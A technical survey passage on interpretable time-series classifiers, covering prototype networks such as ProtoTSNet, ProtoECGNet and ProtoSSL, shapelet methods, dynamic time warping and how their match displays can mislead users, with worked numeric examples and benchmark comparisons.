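Suppose the closest own-class prototype lies at a squared distance of 0.3 from some window of a training series, and the closest prototype of another class at 0.9. The series then contributes 0.3 to the first sum and −0.9 to the second. The clustering term has a weight of 0.08 and the separation term 0.008, so bringing the right prototype closer by 0.1 lowers the loss ten times as much as pushing the wrong one away by 0.1. (The paper lists the second weight as −0.008, which would cancel the minus sign in the formula. Presumably the code leaves that sign out of the term.)

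Neither term keeps prototypes of the same class apart. The clustering term only requires each series to be near one prototype of its class, so a second prototype can end up in the same place as the first.

Projection replaces each prototype with the closest latent window from the training data. The next cycle's joint stage moves the prototypes away from the data again, but the last cycle ends with projection and last-layer training, so every prototype in the finished model comes from a real recording.

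Even a small shift in a prototype can change the scores considerably, because the similarity is so steep near zero distance. A window that coincides with a prototype scores 9.21, but if projection moves the prototype by a squared distance of 0.05, the same window scores 3.04. This is a good reason to retrain the last layer after each projection.

### Accuracy on the UEA datasets

Małkus and colleagues compared ProtoTSNet with seven other methods on the 30 original UEA datasets, using ten prototypes per class. Its average rank was 3.90, against 2.73 for ROCKET, which uses random convolution kernels, and 3.03 for LITEMVTime, a network that produces saliency maps afterwards. Among the three methods with built-in explanations, ProtoTSNet ranked first, ahead of a shapelet transform (4.43) and PETSC (5.30), which looks for frequent symbolic patterns.

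ProtoTSNet's first place depends on a ranking rule that counts runs as the worst result if they exceeded the available computing resources. The shapelet transform failed in this way on five datasets. On the 25 that both methods completed, the shapelet transform was more accurate on 13, ProtoTSNet was more accurate on 11, and they tied on one. However, the shapelet method passes its distances to a rotation forest, an ensemble of decision trees that is hard to interpret, so it is still easier to follow how ProtoTSNet gets from a match to a prediction. ROCKET's rank also includes four failed runs. On the 26 datasets it completed, it was more accurate than ProtoTSNet on 19, less accurate on 6, and tied on one.

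The results differ greatly between datasets. On DuckDuckGeese, a set of bird calls with 1,345 channels, ProtoTSNet scored 68.8 per cent and ROCKET 52.0. On EigenWorms, a set of recordings of roundworm movements, ProtoTSNet scored 38.9 per cent and ROCKET 90.8.

An ablation tested the grouped encoder and the pretraining:

| Encoder | Pretraining | Average rank among the four |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped | yes | 1.90 |
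| Ordinary | no | 2.33 |
| Ordinary | yes | 2.43 |
| Grouped | no | 3.03 |

Only the difference between the two grouped versions is statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports pretraining the grouped encoder but doesn't show that the grouped encoder is more accurate than an ordinary one. All four versions used the settings that cross-validation had chosen for the full model, which probably favours that model. On EigenWorms, the ordinary encoder without pretraining scored 57.7 per cent, almost 19 points more than the full model.

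### How long the prototypes are

Cross-validation also chose the prototype length for each dataset, and on 10 of the 30 it chose the full length of the series. The latent series then contains only one window, so taking the maximum over time has no effect. These models can explain a classification only by the resemblance between two whole recordings, as ProSeNet does, so ProtoTSNet's claim to show a local pattern doesn't apply to them. Their accuracy is also weak evidence about prototypical parts, and they include the model for HandMovementDirection, where ProtoTSNet beat all seven competitors.

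On another seven datasets, the prototype is half as long as the series, so it can still cover much that has nothing to do with the class. Five datasets use prototypes only 1 per cent as long as the series. For DuckDuckGeese, with 270 time steps, that is two or three steps, too few for a user to recognise a shape.

Full-length prototypes can also leave the model with many duplicates. ERing, a hand-gesture dataset, has six classes and 30 training series, and ProtoTSNet uses 60 prototypes for it. Each series provides only one full-length latent window, so projection maps the 60 prototypes onto at most 30 windows, and at least half of the prototypes must duplicate others.

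### Hand movements in Libras

Libras contains 15 types of hand movement from Brazilian sign language, recorded as horizontal and vertical positions over 45 time steps. Małkus and colleagues reduced the number of prototypes to two per class for this study to show them all. One prototype is an arch, and another is a short zigzag. In some classes the two prototypes are distinct movements. In others they come from the same training example and cover either different parts of it or essentially the same part.

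The study measured how often the prototype most similar to a test series belongs to that series' true class. The median rate across classes is about 90 per cent, but the rate is only 8 per cent for class 2 and 40 per cent for class 7. Users shown only the best match would see a prototype from a different class for nearly every class-2 movement.

The model can still classify such cases correctly, because the last layer adds up all the similarities. Averaged over the 15 classes, 81 per cent of test series are most similar to a prototype from their own class, while the model classifies 85.6 per cent correctly. If the classes are the same size, at least 4 per cent of the test series must have been labelled correctly even though their best match came from the wrong class. For these series, showing only the best match would mislead the user, who would also need to see the weights.

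The weights can be confusing because training can change their signs. Some prototypes ended up as positive evidence for several classes. Many others counted against classes, so the user has to follow arguments of the form "this isn't class 1, because it resembles class 2". A penalty on negative weights removes most of them but lowers accuracy. The weakest of three penalties gave 88.3 per cent, the middle one 85.6 and the strongest 85.2. With ten prototypes per class and the weakest penalty, accuracy was 90.1 per cent.

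### The channel-importance score

ProtoTSNet's prototypes span all channels, so a highlighted stretch shows when the match occurred but not which channel mattered. To fill this gap, Małkus and colleagues compute a score for each channel *m* from the masks and the mixing weights:

I_m = Σⱼ | Σᵢ δᵢₘ wᵢⱼ |

Here δᵢₘ is 1 if encoder group *i* receives channel *m* and 0 otherwise, and wᵢⱼ is the weight from group *i* to latent feature *j*. If two groups receive a channel and their weights to the only latent feature are 0.5 and 0.3, the channel scores 0.8. In a test on artificial data, a channel that contained only noise had a low score.

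Małkus and colleagues point out two limits. The score applies to the model as a whole, so it can't say which channel was responsible for one match or even for one prototype. It also depends on the reception. When *r* is high, nearly every group receives nearly every channel, and a useless channel gets credit for the useful ones that share its groups. They recommend starting with a high value and lowering it until accuracy begins to drop. (With only two channels, as in Libras, even r = 0.9 leaves each group with one channel, so this kind of mixing can't occur.)

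The formula has two further weaknesses. If the weights in the example were 0.5 and −0.5, the channel would score zero, even though the two groups compute different things from it and the latent feature could depend on it heavily. The score also doesn't account for the size of the group outputs. If a group's outputs become ten times larger and its mixing weights ten times smaller, every prediction stays the same, but that group's contribution to the scores falls to a tenth. The penalty on mixing weights favors such a change. The score is useful for finding channels that may be irrelevant, but confirming that a channel is irrelevant requires removing or altering it.

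### ShapeNet and segments encoded in isolation

ProtoTSNet encodes the whole series and then takes windows from the result, whereas *ShapeNet* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2021) cuts out segments before encoding them. *ShapeNet* chooses shapelets for multivariate series, where candidates can't be compared directly because they come from different channels and have different lengths. Its encoder ends with a maximum over time and a linear layer, so it turns a segment of any length into a fixed-size vector.

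The procedure has four steps:

1. Sliding windows of several lengths cut candidate segments from every channel of every training series.
2. The encoder learns to place similar segments close together. Each training example consists of an anchor segment, several segments from the same cluster and several from other clusters.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the resulting vectors. ShapeNet takes the segment nearest to the centre of each cluster and ranks these segments by the size of their cluster and their distance from the others.
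4. The original curves of the top *k* segments become the shapelets. A linear support vector machine classifies each series by its distances to them.

The pseudocode in Li and colleagues' supplement confirms that the encoder receives each candidate segment in isolation. The algorithm cuts the segment from one channel, stores it and embeds it later, so nothing outside the segment can affect its vector.

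According to the supplement, ShapeNet uses its encoder's latent space only to choose the shapelets, not to make predictions. Each final feature is the smallest mean squared difference between a shapelet and the raw signal of the same channel, so the curves ShapeNet can display are exactly the ones it compares. A linear classifier then gives each distance a fixed weight. This makes ShapeNet one of the easiest neural designs to explain faithfully.

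However, ShapeNet chooses curves without using class labels. Large clusters of common shapes rank highly even if those shapes occur equally often in every class, and the classifier must then learn which are useful. ShapeNet also combines the channels only when the classifier adds up the distances, so it can use the fact that two patterns both occur in a series, but not whether they occur at the same moment.

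Li and colleagues report that ShapeNet had the best accuracy of the methods they compared on 14 of the 30 UEA datasets. But in the later retraining by Lee and colleagues, ShapeNet had the lowest mean accuracy of the shapelet methods on the same collection.

Cutting out a segment before encoding it can give a very different result from encoding the whole series first. For example, if a network encodes the segment (0, 2, 0) alone, with zeros added at both ends, the kernel (−1, 0, 1) outputs (2, 0, −2). If the same segment is encoded within the series (4, 0, 2, 0, 4), the outputs at its three positions are (−2, 0, 2), with the signs reversed. A prototype projected onto the segment as encoded within the series would therefore represent something different from what the three displayed values suggest.

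A segment's surroundings can help a classifier, since the same small wave in an ECG may mean different things depending on what came before it. Encoding each segment in isolation loses that context, but it means the segments shown to the user contain all the information used to match them.

### ProtoECGNet's three kinds of prototype

A single prototype length is a poor fit for ECGs, because some diagnoses depend on one beat and others on the spacing of many. Sethi and colleagues therefore gave ProtoECGNet three branches. A cardiologist and an internist divided the 71 labels in PTB-XL between them, according to the kind of evidence a reader would look for:

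| Branch | Labels | What a prototype covers | Prototypes per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 16 | the whole recording | 5 |
| Local shape | 52 | about 0.94 seconds, all leads | 18 |
| Whole-trace findings | 3 | the whole recording, all leads | 7 |

All three branches receive the full ten seconds from twelve leads. The rhythm branch averages its features over time, so its prototypes have no position in time, much like the whole-series prototypes of the previous section. In the local-shape branch, the first kernel spans all twelve leads, and each prototype covers three of the encoder's 32 latent steps. The branch for whole-trace findings, such as the effects of an electrolyte disturbance, uses the same encoder, but its prototypes cover all 32 steps.

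To explain a prediction of atrial flutter, Sethi and colleagues show a test recording and a training recording with lead II highlighted in both. They say they highlight this lead to help viewers interpret the rhythm. The model's rhythm branch uses all twelve leads, so the highlight is not evidence that lead II was decisive.

Because one recording can have several diagnoses, the training had to change. The clustering term pulls a recording towards prototypes of any of its labels, and the separation term pushes it away only from prototypes with none of its labels. A new contrastive term lets prototypes of diagnoses that often occur together stay similar and pushes the others apart. Co-occurrence is the number of recordings with both diagnoses divided by the number with at least one. If one diagnosis appears in 100 recordings, another in 150, and both in 50, the value is 50/200 = 0.25.

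Projection searches the training recordings with the prototype's diagnosis for the most similar latent segment. This restriction is explicit, unlike in ProtoTSNet's description of the step. But the label applies to the whole recording, so the chosen second of signal may show a normal beat or another condition the patient has. Letting prototypes of related diagnoses resemble each other makes it more likely that the segment shows another condition.

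A final linear layer combines the similarities from all branches. The table lists 1,037 prototypes in total, and the score for each of the 71 diagnoses can depend on all of them. Training penalises the weights between a diagnosis and other diagnoses' prototypes, which should make many of these weights small. An explanation that shows one prototype may still leave out much of what contributed to the score, even for a diagnosis with 18 prototypes of its own.

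Sethi and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random recording with a diagnosis above a random one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the 71 labels, ProtoECGNet reached 0.913, and an opaque network of a similar type reached 0.925. With each label weighted by its number of positive recordings, they reached 0.907 and 0.908, respectively. The unweighted average is less stable because a few labels have only one positive recording in the test set.

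The division into branches seems to matter less for accuracy than the contrastive term. A single branch with local prototypes, trained on all 71 labels, reached 0.909, while the full model without the contrastive term reached only 0.886. However, Sethi and colleagues ran 1,000 trials to tune the loss weights for the models with this term and took the weights for the others from an earlier paper on brain recordings, so some of the improvement could come from the tuning.

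### ProtoSSL's prototypes without labels

Song and colleagues, who include two of ProtoECGNet's authors, reversed the usual order in ProtoSSL. The network first learns 1,000 prototypes from ECGs without using diagnoses, then assigns them to the diagnoses in a particular dataset. Hospitals with few labelled recordings can then reuse prototypes learned from a much larger collection.

ProtoSSL cuts each ten-second ECG into 19 overlapping windows of one second and encodes each window separately, as ShapeNet does with its candidates. A prototype's activation is its highest cosine similarity to any window. Song and colleagues chose this design because ProtoECGNet's highlighted intervals don't account for the full receptive field of its features. They acknowledge that the prototypes may not capture rhythms well, because a one-second window rarely contains more than one or two beats.

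The training data come from the Harvard-Emory ECG Database (HEEDB). For each ECG, the network computes its activations for all 1,000 prototypes. The loss favours similar activations for two ECGs from the same patient and different ones for ECGs from different patients. This should make patterns that persist in a patient for years easier to learn than those that come and go. A second term keeps the prototypes apart by penalising short distances between nearest neighbours. It takes the logarithm of each distance before averaging, so a single pair of near-duplicates raises the loss sharply, whereas it can have little effect on the penalty used by Gee and colleagues.

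To assign prototypes to diagnoses, ProtoSSL measures how strongly each pair is associated. It takes the prototype's mean activation in recordings with the diagnosis, subtracts its mean in recordings without it, and divides the difference by the typical spread within the two groups. For example, means of 0.6 and 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups give an association of 2. An algorithm then assigns 14 prototypes to each diagnosis, using no prototype twice, so that the total association is as large as possible.

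Maximizing the total association can assign a prototype to a diagnosis other than the one it is most strongly associated with. Suppose prototype 1 has associations of 1.0 with diagnosis A and 0.9 with B, and prototype 2 has 0.8 with A and 0.1 with B. Assigning prototype 1 to A and prototype 2 to B gives a total of 1.1, while the opposite assignment gives 1.7, so the algorithm labels prototype 1 as evidence for B. On PTB-XL, the 71 labels also need 994 of the 1,000 prototypes, so even prototypes with weak associations must represent some diagnosis.

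After assignment, projection attaches each prototype to the most similar window from a recording with the right diagnosis, and a logistic regression learns to predict each diagnosis from all the activations. In the "frozen" version, the encoder doesn't change. In the fine-tuned version, the encoder and prototypes first train further on the labelled data. The table gives the average AUROC on six ECG datasets:

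| Dataset | ProtoSSL, fine-tuned | ProtoSSL, frozen | Prototypes learned from labels | Same frozen encoder type, no prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext (structural heart disease) | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.805 | 0.824 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG (diagnoses and outcomes) | 0.813 | 0.806 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| ZZU pECG (children's heart conditions) | 0.815 | 0.776 | 0.790 | 0.810 |
| PTB-XL (ECG findings) | 0.911 | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.878 |
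| CinC Georgia (ECG findings) | 0.883 | 0.845 | 0.862 | 0.851 |
| CODE-15% (ECG findings and mortality) | 0.966 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.964 |

Fine-tuned ProtoSSL scored higher on all six datasets than prototypes learned directly from each dataset's labels. The frozen columns isolate the effect of the prototype layer, because both encoders had the same architecture, pretraining data and type of pretraining loss. The layer lowered the score by 0.034 on the children's ECGs and 0.015 on CODE-15%, but did not lower it on MIMIC-IV-ECG or PTB-XL. Some opaque models still score higher on some tasks. ECGFounder, which learned from HEEDB's labels, reached 0.930 on PTB-XL and 0.915 on CinC Georgia.

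ProtoSSL's advantage over learning prototypes from labels is larger when data are scarce. With 273 labelled recordings from PTB-XL, fine-tuned ProtoSSL reached 0.768, while the model trained directly on the labels reached 0.618. Prototypes learned from another dataset's labels can work better than ProtoSSL's if the tasks are similar. With 256 recordings from CODE-15%, ProtoSSL reached 0.815, while a frozen model with prototypes learned from HEEDB's 20 diagnostic labels reached 0.897.

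Some evidence suggests that the unlabelled prototypes correspond to recognisable conditions. The same prototype was independently assigned to right bundle branch block, a delay in the electrical signal to the right side of the heart, in three datasets. Song and colleagues searched HEEDB for the recording closest to this prototype, ignoring labels, and found one with this diagnosis and its typical wave shape. This is a single example, chosen because the assignment was the same in all three datasets.

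### What projection costs

Neither Małkus and colleagues nor Sethi and colleagues compare their finished model with one that skips projection. Song and colleagues do, for frozen ProtoSSL on EchoNext. They compared the usual projection, restricted to recordings with the right diagnosis, with projection onto any training recording and with no projection at all:

| Labelled recordings | Right diagnosis only | Any recording | No projection |
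|---|---|---|---|
| 72,475 | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.823 |
| 4,096 | 0.797 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1,024 | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.772 |
| 256 | 0.720 | 0.741 | 0.731 |

With plenty of data, projection did not reduce performance. With 256 recordings, the usual projection, which only uses recordings with the prototype's diagnosis, lowered performance by 0.011 compared with no projection. Projection onto any recording was slightly better than no projection, so tying prototypes to real segments doesn't seem to cause the drop. Song and colleagues suspect that rare diagnoses leave too few recordings to choose from. Removing the restriction would avoid this, but the explanation for a diagnosis might then show a patient who doesn't have it.

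Projection can reduce performance more if it happens before a model moves to a new dataset. For prototypes learned from HEEDB's labels and then fine-tuned on all of EchoNext, projecting them onto HEEDB before fine-tuning lowered the AUROC from 0.807 to 0.782.

On EchoNext, using fewer prototypes reduced accuracy more than tying them to real recordings did. The models in the "right diagnosis only" column use 83 prototypes for each of the 12 diagnoses, or 996 in total, which is too many for anyone to inspect. With the default of 14 per diagnosis, or 168 in total, the AUROC on the full training set falls from 0.824 to 0.810.

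## Matching under changes of position, scale and speed

A model can use fewer prototypes if each one also matches later, larger or slower copies of its pattern. But this makes the explanation less informative, because two inputs that look quite different when plotted beside a prototype can be the same distance from it, and that distance then can't explain why the model treats them differently.

The table compares a small bump, (0, 1, 2, 1, 0), with altered copies of itself. The third column shows the smallest squared Euclidean distance between the bump and any five-point window of the altered series, and the fourth lists a way of matching that gives a distance of 0.

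| Change | Altered series | Best window | Matching that gives 0 | What the displayed bump then doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps later | (0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0) | 0 | sliding the bump along and keeping the minimum | when it occurred |
| Raised by 3 | (3, 4, 5, 4, 3) | 45 | subtracting the mean of each window | its level |
| Doubled in amplitude | (0, 2, 4, 2, 0) | 6 | z-normalising each window | its height |
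| Half speed | (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | taking every second point, or DTW | how long it lasted |
| Peak held longer | (0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0) | 5 | DTW | how long each part lasted |

### Offset and amplitude

Z-normalisation turns the bump and its doubled copy into the same curve, (−1.07, 0.27, 1.60, 0.27, −1.07). It also turns (0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0) into that curve, although in many recordings such small changes would be sensor noise. If a model matches normalised windows but the figure plots them in their original units, the user sees heights that had no effect on the match.

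Some methods work on the differences between neighbouring values, which removes the offset but keeps the amplitude. The bump and its raised copy both become (1, 1, −1, −1), while the doubled copy becomes (2, 2, −2, −2).

Whether to normalise is a modelling decision that benchmarks don't settle. Guillaume, Vrain and Elloumi (2021), in *Random Dilated Shapelet Transform*, point out that a normalised distance can't separate two classes that contain the same pattern at different scales. Because the importance of scale depends on the application, they normalise each shapelet at random, with a probability of 0.8 by default. Samsten and Lee (2024), in *Castor*, a related method, found that normalising only some shapelets gave better accuracy than normalising all or none, and they normalise half of their groups of shapelets. In models like these, two shapelets that look the same on a plot can be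 matched differently, so each plot needs a label to show whether amplitude counted.

### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping pairs the points of two series in order, but lets one point pair with several neighbours in the other series. For a series *x* with *n* points and a series *y* with *m*, it fills a table by the recursion

r(i, j) = (xᵢ − yⱼ)² + min{ r(i−1, j−1), r(i−1, j), r(i, j−1) }

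Each table entry r(i, j) is the smallest cumulative distance for aligning the first *i* points of *x* with the first *j* points of *y*, so the DTW distance is r(n, m). The table starts with r(0, 0) = 0 and infinity everywhere else on its border. The three options inside the minimum are to advance in both series, only in *x*, or only in *y*.

The best alignment pairs each point of the bump with two equal points of its half-speed copy, so the total distance is 0. Series of five and ten points have 5,641 alignments, and the recursion finds the best one by filling in a table of 50 entries.

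DTW gives 0 exactly when two series become identical after runs of repeated values are merged. A bump whose peak lasts a thousand steps therefore matches as well as the original, unless the program limits how far the alignment may stretch. DTW does not correct for differences in amplitude. The doubled bump stays at a distance of 6, because each 1 in the original differs by at least 1 from every value in the doubled bump, and the doubled bump's peak of 4 differs by at least 2 from every value in the original.

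Training a prototype under DTW requires a gradient. Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, note that the gradient of DTW jumps whenever a small change in the series makes a different alignment the cheapest. They replace the minimum in the recursion with

min_γ(a₁, …, aₖ) = −γ log Σᵢ e^(−aᵢ/γ)

which is smooth for any γ above 0 and approaches the ordinary minimum as γ shrinks. (It is a relative of the soft minimum that learned shapelets use over positions.) The gradient for point *xᵢ* is then

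2 Σⱼ Eᵢⱼ (xᵢ − yⱼ)

where Eᵢⱼ is the share of alignments that pair *xᵢ* with *yⱼ*, giving cheap alignments more weight. Soft-DTW takes every alignment into account, so a figure that draws only the best one may leave out part of the calculation.

Soft-DTW isn't quite a distance, because it can be negative, even between a series and itself. For example, the series (0, 1) has three alignments with itself, with total differences of 0, 1 and 1, so with γ = 1 its soft-DTW to itself is −log(1 + 2e⁻¹) ≈ −0.55. *Soft-MSM* (2026) describes a correction that subtracts half of each series' soft-DTW with itself from the soft-DTW between the two series. The corrected value is never negative and is 0 for identical series.

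### Shapelets and prototypes matched by DTW

*Learning DTW-Shapelets for Time-Series Classification* (2016) replaces the Euclidean distance in Learning Time-Series Shapelets with DTW, because a Euclidean model needs a separate shapelet for each time-warped version of the same pattern. The paper reports better results than existing methods on 11 UCR datasets and a synthetic one. The UCR archive then held 85 datasets, so these results show that the idea can work but not how often it helps.

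DTW also changes how to interpret a plot of the shapelet. The curves (0, 1, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0) have the same perfect matches, so users can't infer from the width of the plotted peak how wide a matching peak should be. Width does affect imperfect matches, because a mismatch at a repeated point counts each time. For example, a flat series of zeros has a DTW distance of 6 from the narrow curve and 14 from the broad one.

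Averaging under DTW can produce more recognisable shapes than averaging point by point, which is useful for prototypes that summarise many series. The point-by-point mean of an early bump, (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0), and a late one, (0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0), is (0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0), a low hump that resembles neither. The early bump is at DTW distance 0 from both series, so it would be a perfect average under DTW. Cuturi and Blondel use soft-DTW to compute such averages.

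Several networks have DTW built in. *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023) describes DTWNet, whose learnable kernels respond by DTW and receive their gradients through the warping path. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Neural Networks and Dynamic Time Warping for Adaptive Time Series Classification*, go further and turn the recursion itself into a recurrent network. (They are not the group that built ShapeConv.)

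Their prototypes start as training series, which an algorithm shortens by repeatedly merging the closest neighbouring values. Shortening the half-speed bump to half its length gives back (0, 1, 2, 1, 0). A prototype without redundant points should rarely need one input step to cover several of its points, so the network drops that option from the recursion:

h(t, j) = (xₜ − yⱼ)² + min{ h(t−1, j), h(t−1, j−1) }

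Each step now depends only on the step before, as in a recurrent network, but the network tolerates changes of speed in only one direction. A prototype of the bump still matches the half-speed copy exactly, but a prototype of the half-speed copy can't match the original bump at all, because five input steps can't pass through ten prototype points. The paper calls the network equivalent to DTW, which is true only when the best alignment never matches one input step to several prototype points.

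Two other parts of the model affect what a user can conclude from a match. The network applies a learned scale and offset to the input before the comparison, so overlaying the raw input on a prototype can make a good match look poor or a poor match look good. The network also applies a softmax to the negative distances to all prototypes and adds up the resulting shares for each class. These shares depend only on the differences between distances. With one prototype in each of two classes, at distances of 100 and 103, the nearer class gets 95 per cent even though the input resembles neither prototype.

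Qu and colleagues tested the network on 85 UCR datasets and singled out 40 that they judged suitable for distance-based methods. On those 40, it beat a nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW on 34 and lost on 1, and it beat ROCKET on 25 and lost on 10. The selection favours a DTW model, and the paper gives no such counts for the other 45. A separate test on six datasets varied the amount of training data. Averaging its results gives:

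| Method | 1% of training data | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTW network | 81.5 | 88.7 | 93.6 |
| Nearest neighbour with DTW | 80.8 | 86.2 | 89.1 |
| ROCKET | 75.2 | 82.6 | 94.9 |
| InceptionTime (deep network) | 74.3 | 82.8 | 94.6 |

Built-in tolerance to warping seems most useful when labels are scarce, because the model doesn't have to learn from examples that a bump and a slower version of it are the same pattern. The opaque methods performed slightly better when trained on all the data.

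### Random dilated shapelets

Guillaume and colleagues handle speed more cheaply, by leaving gaps between the points of a shapelet. With dilation *d*, the squared distance at position *i* is

Σⱼ (x₍ᵢ₊₍ⱼ₋₁₎d₎ − sⱼ)²

With *d* = 2, the bump matches its half-speed copy exactly. It also matches (0, 9, 1, 9, 2, 9, 1, 9, 0) exactly, because the comparison skips the 9s. A plot that joins a dilated shapelet's points with lines therefore suggests a smooth shape, although the model does not use the values between those points. Separate dots would be better.

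A single dilated shapelet fits only one speed, so the method uses many. By default, it cuts 10,000 shapelets of 11 points from random places in the training series. It sets each dilation to 2 raised to a random power, rounded down, so that large gaps don't outnumber small ones. For series of 352 points, the dilations run from 1 to 31, and about a fifth of the shapelets have no gaps.

Each shapelet produces three features: its smallest distance to the series, the position where that distance occurs, and an occurrence count, which is the number of positions where the distance falls below a threshold λ. To set λ, the algorithm computes the shapelet's distances to a training series from the shapelet's own class and draws a value between the 5th and 10th percentiles of those distances.

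The count is easy to misread, because it counts starting positions and not separate occurrences. Here are the squared distances of the bump to a series with one bump and a series with two:

| Series | Squared distance at each position | Below 1 | Below 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0, 4, 9, 7, 6 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0) | 0, 5, 12, 5, 0 | 2 | 2 |

With the looser threshold, both series have a count of 2, so an explanation such as "this pattern occurs twice" should mark the positions of the two matches.

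Middlehurst and colleagues measured a mean accuracy of 87.6 per cent for random dilated shapelets on 112 UCR datasets, against 86.4 per cent for the shapelet transform. Normalisation may account for part of this lead. Guillaume and colleagues found that their random dilated method ranked level with the shapelet transform when it used no normalised shapelets, although changing the proportion of normalised shapelets generally made little difference. Random dilated shapelets were worse at ranking predictions by confidence, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.958 for the shapelet transform.

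The final classifier is linear, but its 30,000 features give it too many weights for a person to interpret. Guillaume and colleagues show the most important shapelet for one class of Coffee, a UCR dataset, along with the distribution of that shapelet's features over the test data. They call this only a basic interpretation.

Castor's features are even harder to interpret because its shapelets compete in groups. At each time step, the shapelet with the smallest distance in its group wins, and one of its features is the sum of its distances at the steps it won. A shapelet can win with a distance of 3 if the others are at 5, so winning doesn't mean that it resembles the series. The same shapelet would get a different value in another group, so a figure explaining the feature would have to show the whole group. Samsten and Lee attribute most of Castor's accuracy to this competition, and they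 report that Castor was more accurate than any other shapelet method they tested.

### Position, number and order

Most shapelet models keep only the smallest distance, and ProtoTSNet's maximum over time has the same effect. In the table of one and two bumps, the minimum is 0 for both series, so this feature can't distinguish them. It also can't distinguish an early bump from a late one. Lee and colleagues' experiments showed that it can't distinguish an upward peak followed by a downward one from the reverse order either.

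Recording the position of the best match restores some of the information about order and spacing. If the upward peak is at step 10 and the downward peak at step 40, the difference between their positions is −30. If they swap places, it is +30, so even a linear classifier can tell the two orders apart. However, two identical peaks share one shapelet, which gives only one position, so their spacing is still lost. The method also records a position when the pattern is absent, because some window is always the closest, and that position may be meaningless.

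*Local shapelets* restricts the search for a match to positions near where the shapelet came from in its original series. This is mainly to speed up the classification of long series such as chemical spectra, where the position of a peak is informative anyway. A copy of the pattern outside the permitted range doesn't count as a match, so the display should show the range along with the curve.

BOSS converts each window of a series into a short "word" of symbols and counts the words, ignoring where they occur. SpatialBOSS restores position by also counting the words separately in parts of the series, such as each half and each quarter. Middlehurst and colleagues describe it as more accurate than BOSS but too demanding in time and memory to include in their comparison. They consider it comparable to a method that scored 84.5 per cent, while BOSS scored 83.4, so the gain is probably about one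 point on average. The gain varies widely between datasets because position helps a lot, but only where the classes depend on it.

### Width and height in an ECG

On an ECG, a tolerant match can ignore changes that matter for diagnosis. A main spike that lasts 0.12 seconds or more suggests a conduction delay such as bundle branch block, and unusually tall spikes can be a sign of thickened heart muscle. Z-normalising each beat removes its absolute height, and DTW can align a normal spike with a wide one while adding little to the measured distance. A network that matches in this way might show a wide beat beside a normal prototype with a high similarity score. A cardiologist would see the difference in width and reasonably assume the model had taken it into account.

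A strict match keeps the evidence, but it requires several prototypes for one pattern. Amplitude also varies with body build and electrode placement, which have no bearing on the diagnosis. For two copies of the bump with amplitudes *a* and *b*, the squared distance is 6(a − b)². If a match requires a distance of at most 1, each prototype covers amplitudes within 0.41 of its own. Covering everything from the original height to three times that height takes three prototypes, and covering four widths as well takes twelve. A user who sees the best match then learns that the beat resembles one of twelve versions of the same shape.

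One compromise is to match the shape tolerantly and give the classifier the discarded information as separate features. Z-normalisation already computes each window's standard deviation, which is 0.75 for the bump and 1.50 for its doubled copy. A DTW alignment also gives the number of input steps that each prototype point covers, which is (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) for the half-speed bump and (2, 1, 4, 1, 2) for the one with the long peak. An explanation could then show that the shape matched and that the excess width raised the score for bundle branch block. Mixing normalised and unnormalised shapelets, as Guillaume and colleagues do, also preserves amplitude, but the evidence is then spread over thousands of weights.

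### Tolerance learned by an encoder

When a distance formula determines the tolerance, a user can work out from the formula which differences it discounts or ignores. *Generalised Interpretable Shapelets for Irregular Time Series* uses learned channel weights, which show how little a mismatch in a low-weight channel counts. It also uses a distance based on the logsignature, a summary of a path that doesn't depend on how fast the path is travelled. For a single channel without time as an extra input, the logsignature contains only the difference between the last value and the first. That difference is 0 for both the bump and a flat line, so this distance couldn't tell them apart.

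Latent matching has no such formula. Małkus and colleagues sum up ProtoTSNet's explanation as "this subsequence" resembling "that prototypical part", but the resemblance is between latent windows, and the encoder's weights determine which changes affect them. Even a very small encoder can match series that look different. The kernel (−1, 0, 1) turns the bump (0, 1, 2, 1, 0) into (2, 0, −2), and a ReLU sets the −2 to zero, which leaves (2, 0, 0). The series (0, 1, 2, 1, −5) produces the same three features, so the two match exactly in latent space, although the second ends in a sharp drop and their squared distance in the raw signal is 25.

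The cause is easy to find here because the ReLU removed all information about falling edges. A deep encoder has many such layers, and the differences it ignores can vary between prototypes. It might ignore amplitude for one wave shape and depend on it for another. Training encourages the encoder to ignore differences that don't help with the training labels. This is often desirable, but a plot of the prototype doesn't show which differences the encoder ignores.

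### Showing what else would match

A display can show how much change a prototype tolerates. For position, aeon's *Shapelet based time series machine learning* shows a series with a plot below it of the shapelet's distance at every starting point. In its example, the distance is lowest at index 39. A single deep, narrow dip means the pattern fits in one place, while equally deep dips elsewhere mean the highlighted match is one of several.

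For amplitude and speed, one can alter the prototype's own segment step by step and plot how the match changes. With the plain squared distance, scaling the bump by a factor *a* gives a distance of 6(a − 1)², so with a limit of 1, the match holds for factors from 0.59 to 1.41. The figure could show this range as a shaded band around the bump. With z-normalisation, the distance is 0 for every positive factor, so the band would fill the plot, showing the user that height doesn't matter. The same procedure works for an encoder if one feeds the altered recordings through the network and plots the similarity scores.

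Real examples usefully complement artificially scaled or stretched signals, which may resemble nothing in the encoder's training data. Besides the closest training segment, a display could show the most varied segments that score almost as high. If the display includes both normal and wide beats, the user knows that the match gives little information about width.

A plot of a match can hide how much the pattern was stretched or compressed. When Lee and colleagues overlay INSHAPE's shared patterns on a series, they first resize each pattern to the length of the selected segment, repeating values to stretch it and averaging them to compress it. The overlay makes it easy to see which pattern belongs where, but part of the close fit comes from the resizing. Plotting the pattern at its original length beside the resized version would show the difference in length.

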